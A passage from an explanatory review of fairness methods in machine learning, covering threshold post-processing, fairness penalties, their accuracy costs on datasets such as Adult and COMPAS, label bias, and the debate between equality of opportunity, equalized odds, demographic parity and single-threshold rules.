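Adjusting thresholds after training can widen a gap between groups that was already small. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which automates the choice of group thresholds, on eight evaluations in areas such as criminal justice, lending and education. The tests covered 21 combinations of dataset and model, using logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. With a demographic parity constraint, the tool narrowed the gap in acceptance rates in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases that started below 5 points.

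Narla's own checks remove most of the failures in the first group. The COMPAS test set included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and a rate based on one person can only be 0% or 100%. Leaving out groups of fewer than 30 people raised the number of successes from 9 to 13 of 14. The remaining failure was a random forest on student data, where the gap rose from 24 to 36 points. The tool had set its thresholds on the same records the forest had trained on and almost memorized. When Narla set them on held-out records, the gap fell to under 1 point. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data, and counting it once changes the original result to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12.

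In the three cases that got worse, the increases were small. The largest was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, in agricultural lending. Narla had also set the tool to maximize balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true negative rate, which gives rare defaults as much weight as common repayments. In agricultural lending, the share of loans predicted to default rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, which leaves more room for a gap in percentage points. The study had no unconstrained baseline with the same objective, so it can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the constraint.

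These counts are for demographic parity, and the study doesn't report the opportunity gap separately. Under an equalized odds constraint, which covers both the TPR and FPR gaps, the larger of the two gaps fell in 15 of the 21 cases. Small groups are an even bigger problem for equality of opportunity, since each TPR depends only on a group's qualified members. A lender should therefore set the thresholds on records the model has not seen, and check that each group has enough qualified people to measure the gap reliably.

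### Combining a fairness loss with thresholds

Woodworth and colleagues recommended using both approaches. Their procedure splits the data in half, trains a classifier on one half with a limit on the gaps in error rates between groups, and uses the other half to correct the gaps that remain. Bechavod and Ligett tried something similar on COMPAS. Their penalized model was 66.1% accurate, with gaps of 2 and 3 points in the two error rates. Post-processing cut both gaps to 1 point and lowered accuracy to 65.9%.

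More recent studies differ on whether the combination beats either approach alone. Zhang and colleagues trained models on two tabular datasets until the gap fell below a preset level, then switched to post-processing. The results usually fell between those of the two methods used separately. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) splits training-time methods into ordinary training and a second step that uses only the ordinary model's predictions and the fairness constraint. The results match those of the original methods almost exactly.

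The best evidence for combining a change in training with threshold adjustment comes from Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*. Their method trains the model so that later threshold changes lose less accuracy. When a lender tolerates a larger fairness gap, the thresholds move away from their fairest positions, and decisions flip for people whose predictions lie between the old and new thresholds. Suppose group 1's fairest threshold is 0.4. Rejecting someone with a 41% chance of repaying, whom the fair rule accepted, lowers the expected number of errors by 0.18, but rejecting someone with a 49% chance lowers it by only 0.02. Their method therefore adds a training term that pulls predictions between the fairest threshold and one half towards the fairest threshold.

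Sakata and Fukuchi scored each method by the area its trade-off curve covers, with larger areas being better. Their method scored higher than thresholds alone on all four datasets, including 0.82 against 0.76 on COMPAS and 0.80 against 0.79 on Adult. The Adult difference is smaller than the variation between runs, and on COMPAS a method that retrains the model for every setting scored 0.84. Sakata and Fukuchi tested only demographic parity, so the gain may not carry over to equality of opportunity.

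### When a fairness loss is still worth using

A fairness loss is most useful when the lender can't use A at decision time. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) says that needing A at that point greatly limits the practical use of methods like Hardt and colleagues'. Without A, the lender must use one threshold for everyone. In the lending example above, the best shared threshold that closes the gap is about 0.8. It gives both groups a TPR of only 60% and makes 45 errors, against 39 with separate thresholds. A fairness loss uses A only in training, where it can change the scores.

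Post-processing can also be attribute-blind, but it then needs a second model. Zhang and colleagues' version estimates the probability that someone with given features and a given label belongs to each group, and uses it to correct the original prediction. With two classes, this directly estimates the η and q of the best rule. If the estimates are good, it can come closer to that rule than a logistic regression with a fairness loss, which is limited to a single weighted sum of the features. But the lender then has to predict every applicant's sex or race to decide on a loan, which it may not want or be allowed to do.

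The other case is a lender with no accurate score to adjust. It may have to use a scorecard with only a few features, or its data may be images or text, where Cruz and Hardt's result is untested. When a model can't use all the information it has, ordinary training may make it rely on features that mostly reveal the group. In Woodworth and colleagues' one-feature example, a fairness loss can lead the model to the second feature and an error rate of 20%, while adjusting thresholds on the ordinary model can't bring the error rate below 50%.

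## What the fairness term costs in accuracy

Most published figures for the loss of accuracy come from the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey. The task is to use facts such as education, occupation and weekly hours of work to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count 45,222 records after cleaning, with one high earner for every 3.03 low earners. The usual sensitive attribute is sex. Y = 1 means high income, so the opportunity gap is the difference between the share of high-earning men and the share of high-earning women whom the model identifies as high earners.

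### Early results for logistic regression

Bechavod and Ligett tested their squared and absolute penalties on Adult, COMPAS, data on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, and data on about 21,000 US law graduates who took the bar exam. The sensitive attribute was race for COMPAS and the law graduates, and sex for the credit card clients. They trained on 70% of COMPAS but only 30% of each of the others, because their solver was unstable on large training sets. Each cell below gives the results with no penalty, the squared penalty, and the absolute penalty, in that order.

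| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gap among people who deserve the good outcome (points) | Gap among everyone else (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.0 / 78.3 / 77.6 | 39 / 9 / 4 | 8 / 0 / 0 |
| COMPAS | 67.2 / 66.1 / 65.4 | 20 / 2 / 2 | 30 / 3 / 4 |
| Credit default | 80.7 / 80.6 / 80.7 | 1 / 1 / 0 | 5 / 2 / 1 |
| Law school | 95.1 / 95.0 / 95.0 | 2 / 0 / 0 | 16 / 0 / 1 |

The third column is the opportunity gap. For Adult and the law graduates, it is the gap in false negative rates. For COMPAS and the credit data, it is the gap in false positive rates, because Y = 1 is the bad outcome.

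On Adult, the squared penalty removed 30 points of the 39-point opportunity gap and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The absolute penalty removed 35 points and lowered accuracy by 2.4. The last two rows show little or no loss of accuracy, but the ordinary models there had opportunity gaps of only 1 and 2 points, so these rows are weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost by closing a large gap.

These runs penalised both error rates, so the figures are for equalized odds, and equality of opportunity should reduce accuracy by no more than this. On COMPAS, the squared penalty reduced accuracy by 1.1 points when it covered both error rates and by 0.8 points when it covered only false positives. But each COMPAS test set has about 1,580 people, so the 0.3-point difference is about five people.

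### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest result for logistic regression on Adult comes from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*. They trained in a single pass over 36,177 records, left sex out of the inputs, and penalised differences between the groups' mean scores regardless of label, which targets demographic parity. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 2 cut the gap in acceptance rates by 41% and lowered accuracy on 9,045 test records by 1.2 points. Most of the reduction came before λ reached 2.

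The table sets this result beside recent ones for other models.

| Study and method | Data | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, logistic regression | Adult | down 1.2 points | acceptance rates: down 41% |
| Asiaee and Aryan, projected boosting | Adult | 85.4% to 81.1% | opportunity: 18.5 to 4.3 points |
| Liu and colleagues, neural network, demographic parity penalty | Adult | 85.6% to 82.4% | opportunity: 8.4 to 20.2 points |
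| Liu and colleagues, neural network, Cauchy-Schwarz penalty | Adult | 85.6% to 83.3% | opportunity: 8.4 to 2.3 points |
| Kenfack and colleagues, tabular foundation model, λ = 0.7 | 120 census tasks | 77.0% to 72.9% | opportunity: 9.8 to 6.5 points |
| Kenfack and colleagues, tabular foundation model, λ = 25 | 120 census tasks | 77.0% to 68.8% | opportunity: 9.8 to 2.5 points |

The third row shows that enforcing one kind of fairness can worsen another. The demographic parity penalty lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and more than doubled the opportunity gap. In the Adult dataset, about 32% of men and 11% of women are high earners. To accept both groups at equal rates, a model has to accept far more women than men relative to the number who qualify in each group, which can push the women's true positive rate well past the men's. That is probably what happened here, although Liu and colleagues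 report only the size of the gap, not its direction.

Some of the accuracy lost in the boosting row comes from early stopping. Projected boosting stops when the next small tree does no better than chance on the original weights. With a loose tolerance it ran for all 100 rounds and lost no accuracy. At the tolerance in the table it stopped after 10 rounds, and accuracy dropped by 4.3 points. Asiaee and Aryan derive a bound on how much the reweighting can weaken each tree, but it is far too loose to explain the loss in this run. The trees' average advantage over guessing fell only from 0.133 to 0.131, while the bound allowed a fall of 0.326. Weighting the training data once, by group and label, is simpler and did better where little accuracy was lost. It cut the opportunity gap from 18.5 to 11.5 points and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

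The foundation-model rows overstate the accuracy lost to fairness for a different reason. The 77.0% is the accuracy of TabPFNv2.5, a much stronger model than the small network that Kenfack and colleagues modified. They also trained that small network without its fairness components on ten of the tasks, and its accuracy was about the same as with λ = 0.7. Most of the 4.1-point drop at that setting therefore seems to come from using the smaller network. Ordinary logistic regression averaged 72.8% over the 120 tasks with a gap of 9.4 points, so the λ = 0.7 version matched its accuracy with a smaller gap.

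### A credit dataset where fairness looked free

Song and colleagues reported that the fairness term caused almost no loss of accuracy on their data about 150,000 borrowers. Their error rate counted a missed defaulter four times as heavily as a false alarm. Without a fairness term, a support vector machine had an error of 0.0401 and a gap of 12.7 points between borrowers under 25 and older ones. At λ = 0.9 the error was 0.0399 and the gap was 0.15 points. Logistic regression's error stayed nearly flat up to λ = 0.4, where the gap was 0.5 points, and then rose.

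Because Y = 1 means delinquency here, this is a gap in the share of defaulters the model catches. The unpenalised model missed a larger share of young defaulters, and the penalty closed the gap by flagging more young people as bad risks. The study doesn't report the gap among borrowers who repaid, which is the gap that matters to applicants.

The loss in accuracy is also small partly because only 1.4% of the borrowers, about 2,070 people, are under 25. About 217 of them defaulted, so closing a 12.7-point gap takes about 28 more correct predictions. Even if the model had flagged every young borrower who repaid, the weighted error over all 150,000 borrowers would have risen by only 0.0025.

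### Comparing the loss with a model's lead over guessing

A model that predicts low income for everyone in the Adult dataset is right 75.2% of the time, by Le Quy and colleagues' count, so accuracy should be measured from that baseline rather than from zero. Bechavod and Ligett's ordinary logistic regression was 80.0% accurate, 4.8 points above the baseline. With the squared penalty, the model lost 1.7 of those points, about a third, and with the absolute penalty it lost half.

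The same step changes how the other datasets look:

- **COMPAS:** The constant guess scores about 55%, so the ordinary model's lead was nearly 13 points and the squared penalty gave back less than a tenth of it.
- **Credit default:** The guess scores about 78% and the ordinary model 80.7%. There was little skill to lose.
- **Law school:** The guess scores about 89%, against 95.1%. This comparison is rough, because Le Quy and colleagues describe a slightly different version of the data, which may define passing differently.

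Some models reported as "fair" simply accept everyone or reject everyone, which leaves no opportunity gap. Asiaee and Aryan compared their method with the reductions method, which had a gap of exactly zero on Adult in all ten random splits. Its accuracy was 76.1%, the share of low earners in the full, uncleaned file. On the German credit data, it again had a gap of zero, and its accuracy was 70.0%, the share of good risks.

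A model can also shrink the gap by treating the better-off group worse. Suppose it identifies 60% of high-earning men and 30% of high-earning women. It can close the gap by raising the women's rate to 60% or by lowering the men's to 30%. Most studies in this section report the gap and the accuracy but not each group's true positive rate, so a reader can't tell which happened. A lender should ask for the rate in each group.

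The studies also start from different baselines. Unpenalised accuracy on Adult ranges from 80.0% for Bechavod and Ligett's logistic regression to 85.4% for Asiaee and Aryan's boosted trees and 85.6% for Liu and colleagues' neural network. That range is wider than any of the drops in accuracy on Adult in the tables above. Differences in models and inputs explain some of it. Bechavod and Ligett used 10 features, while Shi and colleagues turned theirs into 102 columns. The baseline can also vary within one study. Liu and colleagues' plain network scored 85.6% in the experiments on sex and 84.4% in those on race, a difference as large as Shi and colleagues' entire drop in accuracy.

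The opportunity gap before any intervention varies even more, at 39, 18.5 and 8.4 points in the same three studies. A claim such as "we cut the gap by 70%" therefore means little without the starting gap, and a loss in accuracy is only meaningful against a baseline from the same study.

### How precisely a test set measures the gap

Shi and colleagues' test set of 9,045 people has about 2,240 high earners. About 15% of those are women, or roughly 335 people. If the true positive rate among them is near 50%, its standard error is

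√(0.5 × 0.5 / 335) = 0.027

or 2.7 points. The 1,900 or so high-earning men add a standard error of 1.1 points, and the gap between the two rates has one of about 3 points. A measured gap of 4 points is therefore consistent with no gap, and with one of 10.

Experiments agree with this calculation. Asiaee and Aryan's test sets were about the same size, and the opportunity gap of their ordinary boosted model had a standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten random splits. On the German credit data, with 200 people in each test set, the standard deviation was between 3 and 5 points for every method except the one that accepted everyone. Their method left a gap of 4.6 points under a loose tolerance and 6.3 under a tight one. The tight tolerance should have given the smaller gap, but the results are too noisy for the order to be meaningful.

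Accuracy is much easier to measure than fairness, because every person in the test set counts towards it and two models tested on the same people agree about most of them. If the models disagree about 5% of the 9,045 people, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of √(0.05/9,045), or 0.24 percentage points. The 1.2-point loss of accuracy in Shi and colleagues' study would then be about five standard errors from zero. A study can therefore be quite sure how much accuracy fell even when it is unclear how much fairness improved.

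The credit data have the same problem, although the dataset looks large. The model catches roughly a third of the 217 young defaulters, so the standard error of that rate is about 3.3 points. The original gap of 12.7 points is too large to be explained by noise. But changing the prediction for one young defaulter moves the gap by 0.46 points, three times the 0.15-point gap that Song and colleagues report at λ = 0.9. They also chose that λ using the same out-of-sample predictions, which tends to make the result look better than it is. A sensible conclusion is that the gap shrank to within about 6 points of zero.

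Maheshwari and Perrot warn that their method may do worse for the same reason when a group has few people. The fairness term also makes the weights less certain. Shi and colleagues show that the usual confidence intervals become too narrow as λ grows, because they are computed as if the penalty were known, although training estimates it from the same data. In their simulations with two groups and ten features, the corrected intervals after 300,000 records were a third wider at λ = 4 than at λ = 0. On Adult, the width hardly changed.

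### What is wrong with Adult

The best-known criticism of the dataset is *Retiring Adult* (2021), by Ding, Hardt and colleagues. They rebuilt a larger version from the original census files, which record each person's actual income, and this let them move the $50,000 threshold.

In 1994 the $50,000 threshold was at about the 76th percentile of income for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicts low income for every woman is therefore right about 89% of the time. Models are usually less accurate for disadvantaged groups, but here a typical logistic regression is more accurate for women (about 93%) than overall (about 85%). Ding and colleagues also found that the size of the gap, and the accuracy that fairness methods lost in closing it, depended on where they set the threshold, so the 1.7-point loss in accuracy is partly due to the choice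 of $50,000.

Their replacement is a set of prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a much larger and newer census survey. The data cover all US states and several years. Kenfack and colleagues' 120 tasks use five of the problems:

- whether a person's income is above $50,000
- whether someone on a low income has public health insurance
- whether a person aged 18 to 35 lived at the same address a year earlier
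- whether a person has a job
- whether a commute takes more than 20 minutes, which is close to the median

They combined each problem with three sensitive attributes (sex, race and age) and eight states, chosen to cover a range of gaps. Each resulting dataset has between 3,500 and 12,000 people, so individual gaps are noisy, but an average over 120 of them is much less noisy. Cruz and Hardt's comparison of training methods with thresholds also drew on this survey.

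Newer data removes the dependence on one old file, but it doesn't settle whether the result carries over to lending or hiring. Nobody uses a prediction of income above $50,000 to decide anything about the person, and a survey contains no applicants whom a lender turned away. Alternatives on Le Quy and colleagues' list, such as the German credit records from 1973 to 1975 and the law school data from 1991, are also old.

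### Why the last points of the gap cost the most

When a model lowers its threshold for one group, the first extra people it accepts have almost a 50% chance of qualifying, so accepting them adds few errors overall. As the threshold drops further, each extra acceptance is more likely to be a mistake.

Take an invented population of 2,000 men and 1,000 women, with 120 high earners among the women. Suppose that above a probability of 0.1, there are 20 women in each band of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the model identifies 75 of the 120, a true positive rate of 62.5%. Lowering the women's threshold one step at a time gives:

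| New threshold | Extra women accepted | High earners among them | Extra errors | Rise in women's TPR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 9 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 7 | 6 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The first step closes 7.5 points of the gap and adds 2 errors among 3,000 people. The third closes 4.2 points and adds 10. All three close 17.5 points and lower accuracy by 0.6 points. As long as the number of people per band is roughly constant, the added errors grow with the square of the distance the threshold moves, so halving a gap adds about a quarter as many errors as closing it.

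Allowing a gap of a few points can avoid most of the loss in accuracy. This fits the reweighting result above, where reducing the gap on Adult by 7 points lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

### What makes one dataset dearer than another

When base rates differ, demographic parity lowers the accuracy of even a perfect classifier, but equality of opportunity does not. To equalise acceptance rates on Adult with the fewest errors, a perfect classifier would have to wrongly accept a further fifth of all women. Women are a third of the data, so accuracy would fall by nearly 7 points.

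Base rates still affect equality of opportunity, but through the model's mistakes. If few women are high earners, a model with limited information gives most women low probabilities, including many who do earn a lot. A shared threshold then misses a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and the fairness term has to close that gap.

Shi and colleagues' second experiment shows that the accuracy lost to a fairness penalty can change a lot as a society changes. They predicted hourly wages for six periods between 1980 and 2015 with a linear regression, penalising the difference between men's and women's average predictions. At λ = 4 the penalty removed about two thirds of that difference in every period, but it increased squared prediction error by 8.4% in 1980 and by only 1.25% in 2011–2015. Over the same years, the strongest penalty's effect on the weight for being female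 halved. The experiment used a regression with a parity criterion and covered only White workers, so its numbers don't transfer to a classifier's opportunity gap.

A model that isn't given A has to close the gap by changing the weights on its other features. This loses little accuracy if the features that separate the groups are unimportant for the prediction, and a lot if they are the best predictors. On Adult, among the five numeric features that Shi and colleagues tracked, the weight on hours worked per week fell the most, by 0.053 on standardised data. The weights on age, capital gains and capital losses each fell by about 0.01, and the weight on education rose slightly.

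Kenfack and colleagues measured the overlap on income data from Alabama. A second model could predict a person's sex, race or age group from the raw features with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Training with λ = 25 lowered that AUC to 0.54. At the smaller λ = 0.7, the AUC for predicting income fell from 0.83 to 0.81. So training could remove some of the network's information about the group and keep most of its information about income.

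COMPAS may be a harder case. Asiaee and Aryan's method reduced the opportunity gap there only from 18.8 to 16.9 points and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. They suggest that the features that predict reoffending may be more closely tied to race than the features that predict income are to sex. They also point out that COMPAS has more even group sizes and base rates, so their reweighting changed little. They didn't test either explanation. The COMPAS gap is measured among people who did reoffend.

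When a group has few qualified people, the gap that the fairness term tries to close is partly noise, and the model gives up accuracy for fairness that doesn't appear in new data. Liu and colleagues think this is why COMPAS, with only 6,172 people, is difficult. Small test sets also make the loss of accuracy harder to measure. On COMPAS with race as the protected attribute, one of their penalties appeared to raise accuracy by 0.2 points, but the accuracy of the network without a penalty varied by about 1 point between runs.

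### When the labels are wrong

All these accuracy losses are measured against the labels in the test data, so they are reliable only if those labels are right. If the labels underrate one group, a fairness constraint can lower the measured accuracy while bringing the model's predictions closer to the truth.

Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 applicants. In each group, 50 applicants look strong, of whom 40 would repay, and 50 look weak, of whom 10 would repay. The best rule accepts only the strong applicants in both groups and is right 80% of the time. Now suppose past loan officers recorded half of group 1's repayers, chosen at random, as defaulters. In the records, only 20 of group 1's 50 strong applicants repay, so a model trained on the records rejects them all.

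| Rule | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on the truth | Recorded TPR, group 0 and group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants in group 0 only | 77.5% | 65% | 80% and 0% |
| Accept strong applicants in both groups | 72.5% | 80% | 80% and 80% |

An auditor with only the records would report that equality of opportunity costs 5 points of accuracy, when in fact it gains 15.

The constraint works here because the mistakes were random. Group 1's recorded repayers are a random half of its real repayers, so a rule accepts the same share of both. Among all rules with equal recorded TPRs, the one that accepts strong applicants in both groups has the highest recorded accuracy. A lender who imposes the constraint therefore finds the best rule without knowing the records are wrong.

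Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved this in general for equality of opportunity. Their proof also covers data from which some of the disadvantaged group's qualified members are missing at random. It needs three conditions:

- Before the bias, the groups are alike, with equal base rates and equally predictable outcomes. Otherwise the best rule may not have equal TPRs.
- Which labels are wrong doesn't depend on the features. If loan officers had misrecorded mainly the weak-looking repayers, the recorded TPR would be too high.
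- The bias isn't too strong. In the example, if the officers had misrecorded more than 75% of group 1's repayers, the most accurate rule with equal TPRs on the records would be to reject everybody.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) reached a similar conclusion through controlled experiments in *Unlocking Fairness*. They varied the amount and type of bias in the data and tested the models on unbiased labels. The conflict between fairness and accuracy largely disappeared, and sometimes the fairer model was more accurate. They argue that researchers are inconsistent when they blame biased labels for unfairness and then use the same labels to measure the accuracy lost by removing it.

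A lender usually has no clean labels to check against. Biased records and real differences between groups can produce the same data, and if the differences are real, so is the 5-point loss in accuracy. Label bias is more plausible in COMPAS than in the Adult dataset, because an arrest leaves more room for an official's prejudice than a reported income does.

### Choosing from a fixed number of places

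Many public programmes can help only a set number of people, and their models can be made fairer with very little loss of accuracy. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied such programmes in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. Each model ranked people by need, and the programme filled its places from the top of the list. They measured accuracy as the share of those chosen who turned out to need the help. After training, they equalised the groups' true positive rates by choosing how many places went to each group. Fairness improved substantially with a negligible loss of accuracy across different budgets, years and group sizes.

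In an invented example, a programme has 100 places, and 100 people in group 0 and 50 in group 1 are in need. At the cutoff, the programme gives ten places to people in group 1 who each have a 38% chance of being in need, instead of to people in group 0 who each have a 42% chance. The expected number of correct choices among the 100 places falls by 0.4, so accuracy drops by 0.4 points. Group 1's true positive rate rises by 7.6 points and group 0's falls by 4.2, which narrows the gap by nearly 12 points.

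The loss in accuracy from the swap is small only if the next people in line have about the same chances as the people they replace. If the next ten from group 1 had a 20% chance each, the same swap would lower accuracy by 2.2 points. People near the cutoff often have similar chances where outcomes are hard to predict, as is common in social programmes, and less often where a model separates people well.

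The finding doesn't carry over directly to a lender with a fairness loss. The programmes used group membership to allocate places, which a lender may not be able to do. They also counted only mistakes among the people they chose, whereas accuracy on Adult or COMPAS is measured over everyone in the dataset.

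## Which fairness criterion to optimise

A fairness loss can target demographic parity or equalized odds as easily as equality of opportunity, so the choice has to depend on how each kind of error affects people and how much the developer trusts the labels.

### Five lending rules on the same credit scores

Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 credit scores issued in 2003 by the US credit bureau TransUnion. They counted as a defaulter anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. The sensitive attribute was race, grouped as Asian, white, Hispanic or black.

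Hardt and colleagues imagine a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of not defaulting. That is the chance at a credit score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. At break-even, 0.82 times the gain from a good loan equals 0.18 times the loss from a default, so a default costs about 4.6 times (82/18) what a good loan earns. They then found the most profitable thresholds under each rule.

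| Rule | What must match across groups | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | nothing | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | the score required | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | loans among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | loans among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | loans among everyone | 69.8% |

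Under equality of opportunity, the lender lost 7.2% of the profit, less than a quarter of what it lost under demographic parity. The single threshold cost the lender almost nothing, but among people who would not default, black people qualified for loans much less often than white or Asian people. Under demographic parity, black people in this group qualified more often than white or Asian people.

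These percentages are not forecasts of what a bank would lose. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account because the higher default rate makes the criteria easier to tell apart. The chance of default on a single new loan at the same cutoff was only about 2%.

### Who pays for poor predictions

The basic argument for equality of opportunity is that a perfect classifier satisfies it, so better predictions make it easier to meet. Hardt and colleagues add an argument about incentives. Suppose a lender knows little about group 1 because few of its members have borrowed before. If the lender only maximises profit, it rejects most of them, which harms those who would have repaid. If the group is small, the lender has little reason to collect better data.

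Under equality of opportunity, the lender has to accept the same share of repayers from both groups. Because it can't pick out group 1's repayers, it also has to accept many of that group's defaulters. The lender now bears the cost of poor prediction, which it can reduce by investing in better data.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, reply that a gap in error rates need not come from poor information. They predicted violent reoffending from the COMPAS data. Their model separated high-risk from low-risk defendants slightly better among black defendants than among white ones, with an AUC of 0.76 against 0.75, yet black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. (Y = 1 means reoffending here, so equality of opportunity requires equal false positive rates.)

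They then deliberately made the predictions for black defendants worse by pooling low-risk and high-risk people and giving everyone in the pool the average risk. The false positive rates matched once the AUC for black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. The black defendants whom this rule would detain are "simply unlucky", in Corbett-Davies and Goel's words, rather than the riskiest.

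The incentive argument holds when a decision maker can set a threshold for each group, because they then never gain by discarding information. It is weaker for an attribute-blind classifier, where closing the gap may mean reducing the weight on a feature that predicts well in both groups.

### When the labels carry the past

The best argument for demographic parity is that it doesn't use Y. If loan officers or police officers discriminated when they created the records, any criterion that conditions on Y inherits their bias. Equality of opportunity can correct for label errors that occur at random within a group, as the earlier example of misrecorded repayers showed, but label errors are often not random.

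Suppose group 1 has 50 people who would repay, but the records show only 25 of them as repayers, all customers of one large branch. A classifier trained on these records accepts 20 of the 25 and none of the others. Its TPR for group 1 is 80% on the records but 40% in reality. If group 0's labels are accurate and its TPR is 80%, the lender satisfies equality of opportunity on the records despite a real gap of 40 points. Checking demographic parity would reveal the low acceptance rate in group 1.

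Accurate labels can reflect past discrimination too. If banks refused mortgages to one group for decades, its members have less wealth today and may default more often. Equality of opportunity takes that difference as given. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that differences in reoffending result from past discrimination, but argue that this doesn't make estimates of present risk wrong or mean that altering the scores would lead to better policy.

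Demographic parity also has a serious weakness. A lender can meet it by accepting the best applicants from group 0 and random applicants from group 1, as long as the acceptance rates match. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on group 1. Because demographic parity ignores Y, checking it won't reveal the problem. Lenders that distrust their labels may do better to look for a cleaner label. In criminal justice, for example, Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest predicting arrests for violent offences rather than for minor drug crimes, because enforcement of minor drug laws varies more by race.

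The choice of criterion also depends on the setting. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where an institution may want or have to accept the same proportion of each group, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

### False positives that equal TPRs leave out

Equality of opportunity does not constrain false positives, which matters most when a wrong acceptance hurts the person accepted. Suppose a hospital uses a model to choose patients for a drug that cures a disease but has severe side effects. The model selects 80% of the sick people in both groups, but also 5% of the healthy people in group 0 and 15% of those in group 1. It satisfies equality of opportunity, yet healthy people in group 1 are three times as likely to suffer the side effects without any benefit. The model violates equalized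 odds, which also requires equal false positive rates.

Equalized odds also prevents a lender from equalizing TPRs by accepting people at random. If only TPRs must match, a lender whose score is uninformative for group 1 can still match a TPR of 75% by accepting a random 75% of the group, including about 75% of its defaulters.

Equalised odds requires the lender's predictions to be no more accurate for any group than for the group it predicts worst. In the credit data, this reduced profit to 80.2% of the maximum, and people who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan in all four groups. Under equality of opportunity, the lender can still use its better predictions for white applicants to turn away white defaulters. Hardt and colleagues defend the resulting difference in false positive rates on the grounds that the lender bears the cost of defaults. That defence is weaker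 if a default also harms the borrower.

### One threshold for equally risky people

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject all these criteria as targets. They would estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using the sensitive attribute if it helps, and apply one threshold to everyone. Suppose detaining a defendant before trial has a cost c and preventing a crime has a value v. Detaining someone who would reoffend with probability r is worthwhile when r × v > c, so the threshold is c/v for every group.

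Error rates still differ under this rule whenever the groups have different risk distributions, a problem economists call infra-marginality. The following invented example has 100 applicants per group, exact probabilities and a threshold of one half.

| Chance of repaying | People in group 0 | People in group 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 10 | accept |
| 40% | 10 | 40 | reject |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | reject |

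Group 0 has 45 expected repayers, and the lender accepts 36 of them, for a TPR of 80%. Group 1 has 30 expected repayers, and the lender accepts 9, for a TPR of 30%. The opportunity gap is 50 points, although any two people with the same chance of repaying get the same decision. Closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy means accepting about 38 of the 40 people in group 1 who have a 40% chance of repaying, while rejecting the ten people in group 0 with the same chance.

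Corbett-Davies and Goel worked through a real case with data from Broward County, Florida. Police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the best threshold is a risk of 25%. To equalise the false positive rates at the lowest cost, a court would need thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The 2018 preprint prints the two numbers the other way round. Only this order lowers the false positive rate of black defendants, and it fits the paper's own remark that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.)

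Under those thresholds, a court would jail a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a black defendant with a 28% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this would detain white defendants needlessly and expose black communities to more crime, since most victims of violence know the offender.

This argument depends on accurate risk estimates, and a calibrated score is not necessarily accurate. A score is calibrated if, in every group, about 30% of the people who score 0.3 have Y = 1, and likewise for every other score. Suppose the lender in the table above knows nothing about group 1 except that 30% of its members repay. It gives all 100 of them a score of 0.3, which is perfectly calibrated, and rejects them all under the same threshold it uses for everyone else. Corbett-Davies and Goel make a similar point about a bank that scores people only by postcode, a practice close to redlining,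 which is illegal. They argue that the decision maker has to use all the information available.

*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) formalises this answer by proving that, within a margin and for well-behaved data, a more accurate classifier departs less from the single-threshold standard, both overall and within each group. A lender with poor predictions for one group therefore fails this standard as well. But the standard doesn't address Hardt and colleagues' concern, which was that the lender should bear the cost of those poor predictions.

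Using all the information can also mean using the sensitive attribute. In the Broward data, women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Applying a single threshold to that score would mean detaining some women who are less likely to reoffend than some of the men released.

Corbett-Davies and Goel allow exceptions to their rule. They say separate thresholds may be justified if detention does more social harm in one community than in another, or if lending to one group improves the long-run distribution of wealth. They don't think equal error rates would identify those thresholds.

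### Why the criteria collide

COMPAS became the standard example because its critics and its maker measured different things. ProPublica showed that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova showed that both statements could be true because the two groups had different reoffending rates.

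Take a group of N people with base rate p. The classifier accepts TPR × p × N people with Y = 1 and FPR × (1 − p) × N people with Y = 0. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of accepted people with Y = 1:

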